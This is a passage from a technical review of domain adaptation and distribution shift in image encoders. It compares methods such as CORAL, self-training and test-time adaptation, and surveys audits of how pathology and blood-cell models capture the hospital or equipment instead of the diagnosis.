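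### Covariance alignment

CORAL matches how the coordinates of the embedding vary together. In its simplest form, it leaves the encoder frozen:

1. Subtract each domain's mean and compute the covariance matrices C_S and C_T.
2. Multiply the source embeddings by C_S^(−1/2), which gives every direction a variance of 1.
3. Multiply the result by C_T^(1/2), which gives it the target's covariance.
4. Train a new head on the transformed source embeddings and their labels, and apply it to the target.

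A later version trains the encoder and adds a penalty proportional to ‖C_S − C_T‖² to the classification loss, where C_S and C_T are the covariances of the source and target features. Both versions can correct a shift that stretches or shrinks all classes in the same way, and the simple version also removes a shared offset. Neither detects whether the classes have swapped places, because a swap can leave the covariance unchanged.

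CORAL can also fail when class proportions change. Suppose two classes lie at 0 and 4 in both domains. If they are equally common in the source, the source variance is 4. If the target has 19 points of one class for each point of the other, its variance is 0.76. CORAL would then shrink the source embeddings to less than half their spread, even though the classes had not moved.

Gardès and colleagues compared both kinds of alignment with ordinary fine-tuning, using the same DINOv3 encoder. DANN is the standard form of domain-adversarial training.

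| Method | iWildCam, macro-F1 | FMoW, worst region | Human Protein Atlas, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.4 | 40.5% | 52.6 |
| DANN | 38.5 | 46.2% | 50.2 |
| CORAL | 38.5 | 45.9% | 41.1 |
| Frozen encoder with a probe | 51.4 | 45.0% | 42.2 |

Alignment improved results on FMoW by more than five points and worsened them on iWildCam by about as much. It did not clearly beat freezing the encoder on either dataset, and freezing requires no target images. Alignment may have done poorly on iWildCam because different cameras record different mixtures of species, so matching embeddings across cameras forces some species' embeddings onto those of others.

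### Self-training on predicted labels

Self-training treats the model's own predictions as labels:

1. Predict a class for every target example.
2. Keep the predictions in which the model is most confident.
3. Retrain the model on them, often together with the labelled source data.
4. Repeat with the new predictions.

Whether retraining a model on its own predicted labels works depends on its starting accuracy on the target data. Suppose class A lies at 0 and class B at 4 in the source data, with the model's boundary at 2. If a shift moves both classes by 1, they lie at 1 and 5, and the model still labels both correctly. Retraining on those labels then moves the boundary to 3, midway between the classes. If the shift instead moves both classes by 3, they lie at 3 and 7, and the model labels both as B. After retraining on those labels, it still labels class A as B.

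But if the same shift of 3 arrives in three steps of 1, and the model retrains after each step, the boundary moves to 3, then 4, then 5, and every prediction stays right. Self-training can follow a gradual shift, such as the drift of an ageing sensor, even when it couldn't correct the same shift all at once. It can't separate classes that have completely mixed, because the predicted labels are no better than guesses. Where the classes overlap only slightly, retraining the encoder on mostly correct labels may separate them.

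### New normalisation statistics at test time

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each coordinate u inside the network:

u′ = γ (u − μ) / σ + β.

Training stores the source mean μ and standard deviation σ and learns the constants γ and β. At test time, a developer can replace μ and σ with the values from a batch of target images. This swap requires no labels and almost no computation. It resembles re-centring in the NEO paper, but acts throughout the network instead of only on the final embedding.

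The repair works for displacement that moves and stretches every class alike. Because it acts before the final embeddings are computed, it can also prevent some losses of class separation. In the earlier example, a changed background silenced a neuron that responds to cats. If the background lowers that neuron's input by the same amount for every image, subtracting the new mean before the ReLU restores the difference between cats and dogs. Once the classes coincide in the final embeddings, new statistics can't separate them.

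A batch with unusual class proportions gives misleading statistics. Researchers have tried to address this on blood cells with class-balanced re-standardisation. Replacing stored source statistics with batch statistics also does not carry over directly to most transformers, because their normalisation layers compute the mean and standard deviation from each input separately and store no source values.

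### A few target labels

The simplest way to use target labels is to train a new head on the frozen encoder. For the detectors of AI-generated images, ten labels per class were enough for a large gain. A new head can correct for any displacement that leaves the classes linearly separable, including one that swaps the classes, which the methods without target labels can't detect.

If the classes have mixed, the developer has to retrain the encoder, which can work only if the inputs still contain the information that the old encoder discarded. Retraining a whole encoder on few labels risks overfitting. When Gardès and colleagues reduced the labelled data from the Human Protein Atlas to 1%, about 940 images, the F1 of full fine-tuning fell from 53.3 to 29.3, while a probe on the frozen FINO encoder still scored 50.9. Those labels came from the training data, not the target, but the risk of overfitting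 is the same.

| Repair | Can it fix displacement? | Can it fix loss of class separation? |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | yes, if it matches the right classes | not reliably |
| CORAL | only a shared offset or change of spread | no |
| Self-training | yes, if most first predictions are right | only slight overlap |
| New normalisation statistics | yes, if all classes move alike | only if applied before the classes mix |
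| Few target labels, new head | yes | no |
| Few target labels, encoder retrained | yes | sometimes, if the inputs still differ |

### DomainBed and ordinary training

Domain generalisation methods cannot use target data, and for years their inventors reported steady progress. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common testbed with seven datasets and nine baseline algorithms, to test this progress. Ordinary training pools the source domains and minimises the average loss. When carefully implemented, it matched or beat the specialised methods across the datasets.

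"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization", which introduced DomainBed, argues that a generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. DomainBed offers three rules, which select the model that does best on held-out data from the source domains, on a source domain left out of training, or on the target domain itself. The last rule uses target labels that a real developer would not have, so it shows what a method could achieve with ideal tuning.

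*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that the evaluation protocol still leaks information. The standard definition of domain generalization doesn't specify which pre-trained weights a method may use, and pre-training may already have taught the model about the target.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, question the datasets instead. A method that ignores misleading features can beat ordinary training only if those features mislead in the target data. They prove that a benchmark suited to testing this should not show a strong positive relation between source and target accuracy, yet most popular ones do. On this view, ordinary training won because relying on misleading features rarely lowers accuracy on these benchmarks. The specialised methods still have to beat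 it on better ones.

The comparison by Gardès and colleagues suggests that, even with a stronger encoder, whether adaptation helps depends on the dataset. DANN, CORAL and a method that gives more weight to the worst-performing group all did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on iWildCam, but five to six points better on FMoW.

### What large pre-trained encoders changed

On the older object benchmarks, large encoders now outperform many adaptation methods. CLIP can classify an image without source training by comparing the image's embedding with those of the class names. DAPrompt adapts CLIP by adjusting its text prompts. In the table, the source-trained figures come from *A Tale of Two Experts* (2025) and the CLIP figures from the survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025). Papers on these benchmarks, such as *VT-DUDA* (2026), normally report only target accuracy,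 so the loss relative to the source is unknown.

| Model | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on the source, unadapted | 59.2% | 49.2% |
| CLIP without source training, ResNet encoder | 71.8% | 84.4% |
| CLIP without source training, ViT-B/16 | 82.4% | 88.9% |
| CLIP adapted with DAPrompt, ViT-B/16 | 84.0% | 89.5% |

Switching from the source-trained network to CLIP with a vision transformer gained 23 points on Office-Home, and adaptation then added 1.6. On VisDA-2017, the switch gained about 40 points and adaptation added 0.6. But CLIP scored only 56.2% on DomainNet, which has many more classes.

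*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) divides the DomainBed images by alignment, which is how well CLIP's embedding of an image matches its embedding of the correct class name. Recent methods excel on the well-aligned images, but all the tested methods struggle on the rest. Part of this difference follows from the division itself, because poorly aligned images are by definition hard for CLIP. The result still shows that a high average can reflect what the encoder learned in pre-training more than what the generalisation method added.

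### Test-time adaptation of EEG models

Most of the methods above were developed for photographs. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, 2026) tested whether they also work on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes. An EEG foundation model is a large encoder pre-trained on many EEG recordings.

The experiment, published in April 2026, covered four encoders and five datasets. Two datasets were part of the encoders' pre-training data, so the main change was to new patients. Two others brought new tasks and recording equipment, and the last used electrodes in the ear instead of on the scalp. For each encoder and dataset, Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun froze the encoder and trained the same small head on labelled data. They then adapted the model to unlabelled recordings from other patients with one of three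 methods:

- **Tent** changes the constants γ and β in the normalisation layers to make predictions more confident. It minimises the entropy −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k.
- **SHOT** keeps the last layer fixed and updates the rest of the model. It combines the same entropy with self-training on predicted labels and a term that spreads predictions over all classes.
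- **T3A** changes no weights in the encoder. For each class, it averages the embeddings of the target examples that the model assigned to it most confidently, and uses the average as a template. A new example goes to the class whose template has the largest dot product with its embedding.

They used fixed settings based on the original methods, because tuning for each dataset would have required target labels. Using five random seeds and three scores per dataset, they made 180 comparisons against the unadapted model. After correction for multiple testing, 145 differences were significant, of which 17 were improvements and 128 were losses. The counts below group their published tests by method.

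| Method | Better | Worse | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 2 | 49 | 9 |
| SHOT | 2 | 47 | 11 |
| T3A | 13 | 32 | 15 |

On TUAB, where the task is to recognise abnormal recordings, Tent and SHOT both reduced the balanced accuracy of the encoder CBraMod from 74.9% to about 50%, which is chance. Larger batches sometimes reduced the damage but didn't bring consistent gains.

Ten of T3A's 13 improvements were in balanced accuracy. The largest was on CHB-MIT, a dataset for detecting epileptic seizures, where T3A raised the encoder REVE-Base from 55.2% to 74.1%. Its AUROC barely changed, from 84.3% to 85.3%. The embeddings evidently ranked seizures well before adaptation, and T3A mainly corrected a boundary that labelled nearly everything as normal. A new head or threshold can repair this kind of mismatch. On several other datasets, T3A raised balanced accuracy for some encoders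 while lowering scores that depend more on the common classes.

Lee and colleagues did not test why the methods failed, and they limit their conclusion to these encoders and methods. All three methods date from 2020 or 2021, and none was designed for EEG. Some would probably have done better with tuning, but a hospital without target labels couldn't tune them, so the experiment is a fair test of using them unchanged.

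### How benchmarks mislead

Tuning on target labels can make a method look better than it is. If 20 versions of a method all have a true accuracy of 70%, and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will score about 73.7% on average. Reporting that score would suggest a gain that doesn't exist. Using target labels to choose when to stop training has the same effect for methods that improve briefly and then deteriorate, as adversarial training did in the digit experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

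A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In the CLIP experiments on iWildCam, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights equally gave a target score of 30.8, and the best mixture gave 33.1. WILDS provides separate validation data from other cameras, which reduces the temptation to use test labels. Gardès and colleagues chose their settings with such data. This is legitimate, but it gave their method labelled examples of a similar shift, which a new user may not have.

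Pre-training data can include the target domain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets from the ImageNet era contained styles absent from the training data, while datasets collected from the web cover many of those styles. CLIP may have been trained on thousands of sketches and clip-art images before it was tested on DomainNet. Its DomainNet score is still a good guide to its accuracy on sketches, but a poor guide to its accuracy on kinds of images that are rare on the web. SigLIP2's low score on wildlife-camera images shows how much accuracy can differ between common and rare kinds of images.

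Benchmarks that weight all classes equally also miss failures that appear when one class is rare. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have equal numbers of test images per class, and VisDA-2017 averages accuracy over classes. A detector that is right for 90% of healthy patients and 90% of sick patients scores 90% on a balanced test. But if only 5% of patients are sick, about two thirds of its alarms are false.

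Balanced data can also favour an adaptation method. Training with SHOT minimises a loss that includes the term Σ q_k log q_k, where q_k is the average predicted probability of class k. With two classes, this term is −0.69 if the averages are 50% and 50%, but −0.20 if they are 95% and 5%, so it pushes predictions towards equal proportions even when 95% and 5% is correct. On CHB-MIT, where seizures are rare, SHOT left REVE-Base's balanced accuracy at about 55%. But the area under its precision–recall curve, which is high when most alarms are real and few seizures are missed, fell from 0.32 to 0.03.

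## What have nearest-neighbour audits of medical image models found?

Most medical image encoders capture which hospital an image came from about as reliably as they capture the disease. In some, the hospital affects which images end up close together more than the disease does. Medicine is a clear test of this problem because hospitals record both the diagnosis and the origin of each image, so an auditor can count how many of an image's neighbours share its diagnosis and how many share its hospital.

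Most of these audits concern pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. A laboratory cuts a thin section from a tissue sample, stains it to make the cells visible and scans the glass slide. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that medical centres differ in each of these steps, and that the differences are unrelated to the patient's condition. But pathology encoders are usually trained without labels and capture any difference between images, including technical ones.

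This can cause harm when origin and diagnosis are linked in the training data. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of these researchers work, describes a model that labelled a clearly malignant patch of tissue as normal with high confidence. The patch came from a hospital the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

### The original Robustness Index

The Robustness Index comes from *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025), published in January 2025. It divides the number of neighbours that share a patch's class by the number that share its medical centre:

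R_k = Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ N_k(i)} 1[y_j = y_i] / Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ N_k(i)} 1[c_j = c_i].

Here y is the class, c is the centre, and N_k(i) contains the k = 50 patches closest to patch i by cosine distance. An index above 1 means the class influences the neighbourhoods more than the centre does.

De Jong and colleagues tested ten encoders on 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive. The patches covered five cancer types and five centres. Not every centre had every cancer type, so the dataset used the 20 available combinations, with ten slides per combination and ten patches per slide.

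Virchow2 was the only encoder with an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow both scored 0.93. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon (0.84). A logistic regression on Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the centre of 99.3% of patches but the cancer type of only 83.0%.

The maximum index on this dataset is about 4, although De Jong and colleagues suggest that an ideal encoder would have an infinite index. If every neighbour had the right class and the centres mixed at random, about a quarter of the neighbours would still share the patch's centre by chance. Patches from the same slide also pull the index towards 1, because they share both class and centre and so add equally to both sums.

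Meseguer, del Amorr and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, compared the Robustness Index with a silhouette score. They used 621 slides of skin tumours from hospitals in Valencia and Granada, which have different scanners. They plotted the embeddings with t-SNE and computed the silhouette score by treating each hospital as a cluster. Across eight encoders, the two measures had an absolute correlation of 0.89. Some agreement is expected because t-SNE arranges points by their neighbours, but the silhouette score has the advantage of not requiring diagnoses.

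Encoders that separated the two hospitals more clearly tended to classify the six tumour types less accurately. The hospital score explained 43% of the variation in accuracy for a simple classifier based on class averages and 35% for a trained one. With only eight encoders, neither result would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The test slides came from the same two hospitals as the training slides, so the accuracies don't show how the encoders would do at a third hospital.

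### Same-center confounders

A low index shows that patches from one centre lie close together, but not that this causes mistakes. To find out whether it does, de Jong and colleagues identified the neighbours that had voted for the wrong class when k-NN misclassified a patch. They call such a neighbour a *same-center confounder* if it comes from the same centre as the misclassified patch.

This analysis covered only breast and colon cancer, the two types available from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. The share was higher for every encoder, and for the closest misleading neighbours in Phikon-v2 it was above 95%. Its k-NN errors therefore came almost entirely from patches from the same hospital that showed a different disease.

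In a t-SNE plot, Phikon-v2's embeddings cluster almost perfectly by centre and much more weakly by cancer type. Such plots may exaggerate the gaps between clusters, but the clusters by centre are real, because logistic regression on the full embeddings also identifies the centre almost perfectly.

Same-center confounders can occur only when the gallery includes labelled patches from the patient's own hospital, so patients from a new hospital can't have them. Their nearest neighbours might instead come from a hospital with a similar stain or scanner, which could mislead the vote in the same way. This analysis doesn't measure how often that happens.

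### PathoROB and the revised index

Kömen and colleagues built a public benchmark, PathoROB, to compare 20 encoders on four datasets covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. It uses a revised Robustness Index that counts only two kinds of neighbour:

- SO neighbours have the **s**ame class and come from an**o**ther hospital.
- OS neighbours have an**o**ther class and come from the **s**ame hospital.

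The index is the total number of SO neighbours divided by the total number of both kinds:

RI = Σ_i SO_i / Σ_i (SO_i + OS_i).

It runs from 0, where all the informative neighbours share only the hospital, to 1, where they all share only the class. For example, a tumour patch from hospital 1 might have these ten neighbours:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 4 | 3 |
| Normal | 1 | 2 |

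The three tumour patches from hospital 2 are SO neighbours, and the normal patch from hospital 1 is an OS neighbour, so the revised index is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The original index is 7/5 = 1.4. Adding another 20 tumour patches from hospital 1 to the neighbours would lower the original index to 27/25 = 1.08, although these patches don't show whether class or hospital matters more. The revised index would stay at 0.75.

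Like kBET and LISI, the index depends on the mix of neighbours expected by chance, so the same score can mean different things on different datasets. With two classes and two hospitals of equal size, random neighbours would give 0.5. One PathoROB dataset has six classes of oesophageal tissue from three centres, with equal numbers in each combination of class and centre. Each patch has five groups of possible OS neighbours but only two of SO neighbours, so random neighbours would give 2/7, or about 0.29.

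None of the 20 encoders was fully robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark for prostate cancer, cites scores from 0.463 to 0.877 and a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. According to BIFOLD, encoders trained on images paired with text reports were also among the best. The hospital could still be identified from the embeddings with 88 to 98% accuracy.

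Kömen and colleagues also found that encoders with a low index generalised less well and made more potentially dangerous errors. They tried two repairs that don't retrain the encoder: stain normalisation, which adjusts the image colours, and batch correction, which adjusts the embeddings. These reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

### CRoMa and the patches that the index leaves out

In July 2026, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens showed in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that the revised index can leave out most of a dataset's patches. A patch counts only if at least one of its k nearest neighbours is SO or OS. On PathoROB's Camelyon dataset, which has 20,400 lymph-node patches from two hospitals, only 10 to 46% of patches met this condition, depending on the encoder. Two encoders' scores could therefore be based on largely different patches.

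The gap arises from the choice of k. PathoROB sets k to the value that gives the best class predictions, which is 11 on Camelyon. The neighbours most useful for predicting the class share both the class and the hospital, and the index leaves these out. Grisi and colleagues found that the first neighbour the index does count (SO or OS) had a median rank of about 149, far outside the 11 nearest.

Their replacement, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), searches as far as necessary. For each patch, it finds the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours, leaving out patches from the same slide, and compares the average cosine distances:

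CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

Suppose the neighbours with the same disease at another hospital (SO) are 0.2 away on average, and those with a different disease at the same hospital (OS) are 0.3 away. The score is then (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A positive score means that the SO patches are closer, and a negative score means that the OS patches are closer.

The table gives results for six of the 20 encoders on Camelyon, where the classes are tumour and normal tissue.

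| Encoder | Class accuracy, k-NN | Hospital accuracy, k-NN | Revised index | Share of patches it counts | Median CRoMa | Patches with CRoMa ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 31.4% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 | 35.9% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 | 13.0% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 | 9.6% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
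| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 | 16.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.01 | 12.1% | −0.44 | 99.3% |

The medians ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and 13 of the 20 were positive. For a typical tumour patch in Hibou-L, tumour patches from the other hospital are about 2.6 times as far away as normal patches from the same hospital. k-NN still classifies 97% of Hibou-L's patches correctly because it can use neighbours from the same hospital. This looks more like displacement than loss of class separation, since the classes remain distinct within each hospital.

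The encoders' ranking depended almost entirely on how accurately k-NN could identify the hospital, which had a rank correlation of −0.94 with median CRoMa and −0.95 with the revised index. Someone who only wants to rank pathology encoders could therefore use hospital accuracy alone. This may not work for other kinds of encoder, though. DINOv2-B, trained on ordinary photographs, had a hospital accuracy of 91.2%, lower than any of the 20 pathology encoders, but its median CRoMa was only 0.05, probably because it also recorded the disease less clearly.

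CRoMa's main advantage is that it gives each patch its own score. For example, Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median score, but CONCH has nearly twice as many patches at or below zero. On all three tissue-patch datasets that Grisi and colleagues used, every encoder had a negative average score on its worst tenth of patches.

The scores also depend on the dataset. Midnight-12k ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on the other two datasets, with medians of 0.40 and 0.58. One of those two comes from TCGA, the only source of Midnight-12k's training images, which may explain part of that result. In a separate test on prostate biopsies, one of four whole-slide encoders had a clearly positive median when the labels were benign and cancerous. When the labels were six grades of cancer, all four medians were negative. Grisi and colleagues caution that the two sets of biopsies also differed in other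 ways.

### Does a low score predict worse classifiers?

A negative CRoMa doesn't mean a classifier will fail at a new hospital. In the earlier two-scanner example, the healthy patient on the new scanner has a CRoMa of −0.92, because the patient's cosine distance is 0.08 from the sick patients on that scanner and 1.92 from the healthy patients on the old one. Yet k-NN classified this patient correctly until the gallery included sick patients from the new scanner.

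A low score is therefore mainly a warning about training data in which hospital and diagnosis coincide. Grisi and colleagues tested this with a procedure from PathoROB. They trained linear probes on a series of equally sized datasets, starting with one in which hospital and diagnosis were unrelated and increasing the link until the hospital alone determined the diagnosis.

They then measured what share of its above-chance accuracy each probe lost. For example, a fall from 95% to 79% on a two-class task loses 16 of the 45 points above chance, or about 36%. Probes on encoders with a higher median CRoMa lost less. The table gives the rank correlation between median CRoMa and the probe's resistance to this loss.

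| Dataset | Hospitals used in training | Hospitals kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| TCGA, four cancer types | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Oesophageal tissue | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The revised Robustness Index predicted the losses at the training hospitals about as well as CRoMa did, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92, so CRoMa's better coverage didn't make it a clearly better predictor for whole encoders. The right-hand column shows only the extra loss from misleading training data, compared with a probe trained on balanced data and tested at the same new hospitals. An encoder could lose little by this measure and still be inaccurate at those hospitals even with balanced training data.

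*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours in controlled staining and scanning experiments. Several of the models were robust, particularly when the training set included a small number of slides with varied stains, as would be expected if the training data are the problem.

CRoMa and both versions of the index also require the auditor to name the confounder in advance. In all of these audits, the confounder was the medical centre, which combines the effects of scanner, stain and tissue preparation. A confounder that nobody has labelled would not show up in the scores.

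### Blood cells: near-perfect at home, poor elsewhere

In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) directly measured the loss in performance on new data. They used images of five types of white blood cell from four public collections, each with its own microscope, stain and preparation method. They froze 15 encoders, trained linear probes on the Acevedo collection, and applied the probes unchanged to the other three. The table gives the macro-F1 of five encoders.

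| Encoder | Trained on | Acevedo (source) | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| RedDino | blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B | photographs | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Lunit-DINO | tissue | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 |
| Phikon | tissue | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |

All 15 encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on the source. Sharma and Tapadiva report drops of 34 to 72% on the other collections, but the individual scores they list imply drops of 29 to 75%. The source scores may be a little too high because patient identifiers weren't always available, so images of the same patient's cells could appear in both the training and test sets.

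DinoBloom-L had the best source score but came tenth on MLL23. DinoBloom-B, a smaller version, labelled 57% of the lymphocytes in MLL23 as neutrophils and only 16% correctly. DINOv2-B, which has no special training on blood cells, labelled 82% of them correctly. As with re-centring, the size of the shift was a poor guide to the loss. Sharma and Tapadiva describe MLL23 as the most shifted of the three targets, but the average macro-F1 was 0.55 on MLL23 and only 0.35 on Raabin.

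To see whether source performance could identify the best encoder for a target, they used each collection as the source in turn, giving 12 pairs of source and target. For each pair, they ranked the encoders by performance on the source and on the target, then compared the rankings. The median rank correlation was 0.65 for k-NN with a single neighbour (1-NN) and 0.45 for linear probes. The linear-probe scores on Acevedo were all within two points of one another, so small differences decided their order.

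The 1-NN ranking was more stable on average but not dependable. From Acevedo to Raabin its correlation was only 0.34. Choosing the encoder with the best source score would have cost the following amounts of macro-F1, compared with choosing the best encoder for each target:

| Target | Chosen by linear probe | Chosen by 1-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Matek | 0 | 0 |
| MLL23 | 0.151 | 0.088 |
| Raabin | 0.064 | 0.129 |

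With equal class proportions in every collection, a linear classifier could again identify an image's collection from its embedding, with an average accuracy of 99.7% across 11 encoders. This accuracy was at least 99% for every encoder, so it could hardly distinguish between them, and it had almost no relation to how much each one lost (rank correlation −0.09). The results of Grisi and colleagues' k-NN test could vary more between encoders, but they compared those results with another property of the embeddings rather than with accuracy on new data.

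Pre-training also complicates the comparison, because DinoBloom's training data included all three target collections but not Acevedo, the source. Its scores therefore don't measure how it would do on unfamiliar equipment, and Sharma and Tapadiva could not separate the effect of this exposure from the effect of the shift. In a controlled test, they fine-tuned another encoder on labelled Matek images. Its macro-F1 rose by 0.28 on Matek and by 0.15 on MLL23, so exposure to a collection can help especially with that collection, though it evidently wasn't enough to protect DinoBloom from the shift.

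### Confidence on new equipment

The probes also became overconfident. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.004 on the source to 0.35 on the three targets. ECE groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. A group with 90% confidence and 55% accuracy, for example, has a gap of 0.35.

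A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Fitting the constant on source data reduced the error only from 0.35 to 0.32, because the probes were already well calibrated there. Fitting it on labelled target data reduced the error to 0.07. A laboratory with a new scanner would therefore need some labelled cells from that scanner before it could trust the classifier's confidence.

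### Class-balanced re-standardisation

Sharma and Tapadiva found that much of the shift consisted of a change in the average embedding. Subtracting the target mean should remove this, but blood samples contain far more of some cell types than others, and the common types dominate the mean. Their class-balanced re-standardisation (CBR) uses the probe's own predictions to reduce this effect:

1. Predict a class for every target cell.
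2. Average the embeddings within each predicted class.
3. Average these class means with equal weight, and subtract the result from every embedding.
4. Divide each coordinate by its typical spread within the predicted classes.

Suppose a new scanner moves the classes in the earlier number-line example from 0 and 4 to 1 and 5. With 19 cells of the first class for each cell of the second, subtracting the ordinary mean would misalign the classes with the source, as before. CBR instead subtracts (1 + 5)/2 = 3, which puts the classes at −2 and 2, the same positions as in the re-centred source.

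But if the scanner moves the classes to 3 and 7, both lie above the boundary at 2, so the probe labels every cell as the second class. With only one predicted class to average, CBR subtracts the same unbalanced mean as the ordinary method. CBR can therefore correct a shift only if the probe's original predictions are accurate enough.

Sharma and Tapadiva tested the methods on each of the three target collections with six mixtures of cell types, giving 18 scenarios. The table shows the average change in macro-F1 over the 15 encoders.

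| Method | Average change | Worst scenario | Scenarios with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary re-standardisation | +0.032 | −0.112 | 6 of 18 |
| SHOT-style adaptation | −0.029 | −0.265 | 10 of 18 |
| CBR | +0.059 | +0.007 | None |
| CBR with true labels | +0.098 | +0.023 | None |

CBR was the safest of the methods that need no target labels, but it recovered only a small part of the loss. It raised macro-F1 by an average of 0.059, after a fall of roughly 0.5. Performance got worse in 29 of the 270 combinations of encoder and scenario, mostly when the mixture of cell types was very uneven. The method needs a batch of at least 32 cells to give stable results. It reduced the calibration error only to 0.29, or to 0.25 when combined with source-fitted temperature scaling.

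### Fine-tuning encoders for robustness

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology encoders instead of adjusting their final embeddings. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (July 2026), they reported that this raised the average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Every encoder improved, and the least robust ones often improved most. Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.47 to 0.81, and from 0.02 to 0.70 on Camelyon alone.

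Fine-tuning thoroughly changed the neighbourhoods in Phikon-v2's embeddings. Filiot and colleagues clustered the embeddings of patches from five Dutch hospitals without using labels, then compared the clusters with the hospitals and with the diagnoses. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. After fine-tuning, agreement with the hospitals fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and agreement with the diagnoses rose from 0.00 to 0.67. The fine-tuning had used no images from these hospitals, so the improvement carried over to new hospitals.

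Performance on other tasks improved much less. Filiot and colleagues report a 43% gain across three benchmarks, but this is a gain in the encoders' ranks, not their scores. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. These gains are useful and suggest that removing information about scanners and stains did little general harm. The paper doesn't describe the fine-tuning method, so other researchers can't reproduce it.

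A fully described alternative followed in November. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduced SPECTRA, which uses a public dataset called PLISM. The dataset contains neighbouring sections of the same 46 types of human tissue, prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven machines. Each location in the tissue therefore appears in 91 versions. Each training step works as follows:

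1. Choose two combinations of scanner and stain, and the same 900 locations from both.
2. Take a patch from the first combination and compare its embedding with all 900 from the second.
3. Adjust the encoder so that the patch from the same location becomes the most similar.

All 900 candidates share one scanner and one stain, so the encoder can find the match only from the tissue. Leaving aside some extra weights for similar tissue, the loss for location i is

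−log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ],

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between patch i in the first combination and patch j in the second, and τ = 0.07 controls how strongly the closest competitors count. Training changes fewer than 5% as many weights as the encoder contains, and the selected versions needed only 100 to 200 steps.

SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven encoders tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. The researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training, so these gains are somewhat overstated. The encoders also became better at matching tissue across scanners and stains absent from training, although the training data included the same tissue locations.

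Diagnostic information changed far less than the index did. Averaged over the PathoROB datasets, the balanced accuracy of k-NN class predictions changed by at most half a percentage point. AUROC on 38 slide-level tasks rose for every encoder, by 0.9 to 3.8 points. But in a separate set of tests, calibration error increased for four of the seven encoders, which matters because the blood-cell probes were already overconfident.

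No one has yet shown that improving the index improves diagnosis at new hospitals. Neither fine-tuning study trained a diagnostic classifier at one group of hospitals and compared its accuracy at others before and after fine-tuning the encoder. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't directly measure robustness on specific tasks under shift. Grisi and colleagues found their correlations in encoders that had not been tuned to score well, and the correlations may not hold for encoders that have. Similarly, training to minimise MMD reduced the measured gap but didn't reduce the target error as much as other methods did.

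In SPECTRA, accuracy on a TCGA dataset of many cancer types fell after fine-tuning in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. The contributing hospital can reveal the type of cancer in TCGA, so the original encoders may have scored well partly by recognising hospitals. If so, the lower score is more realistic and performance elsewhere shouldn't suffer. But fine-tuning may also have removed real information about the disease, and only results from other hospitals could show which explanation is right.

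## When can a model be relied on outside its training data?

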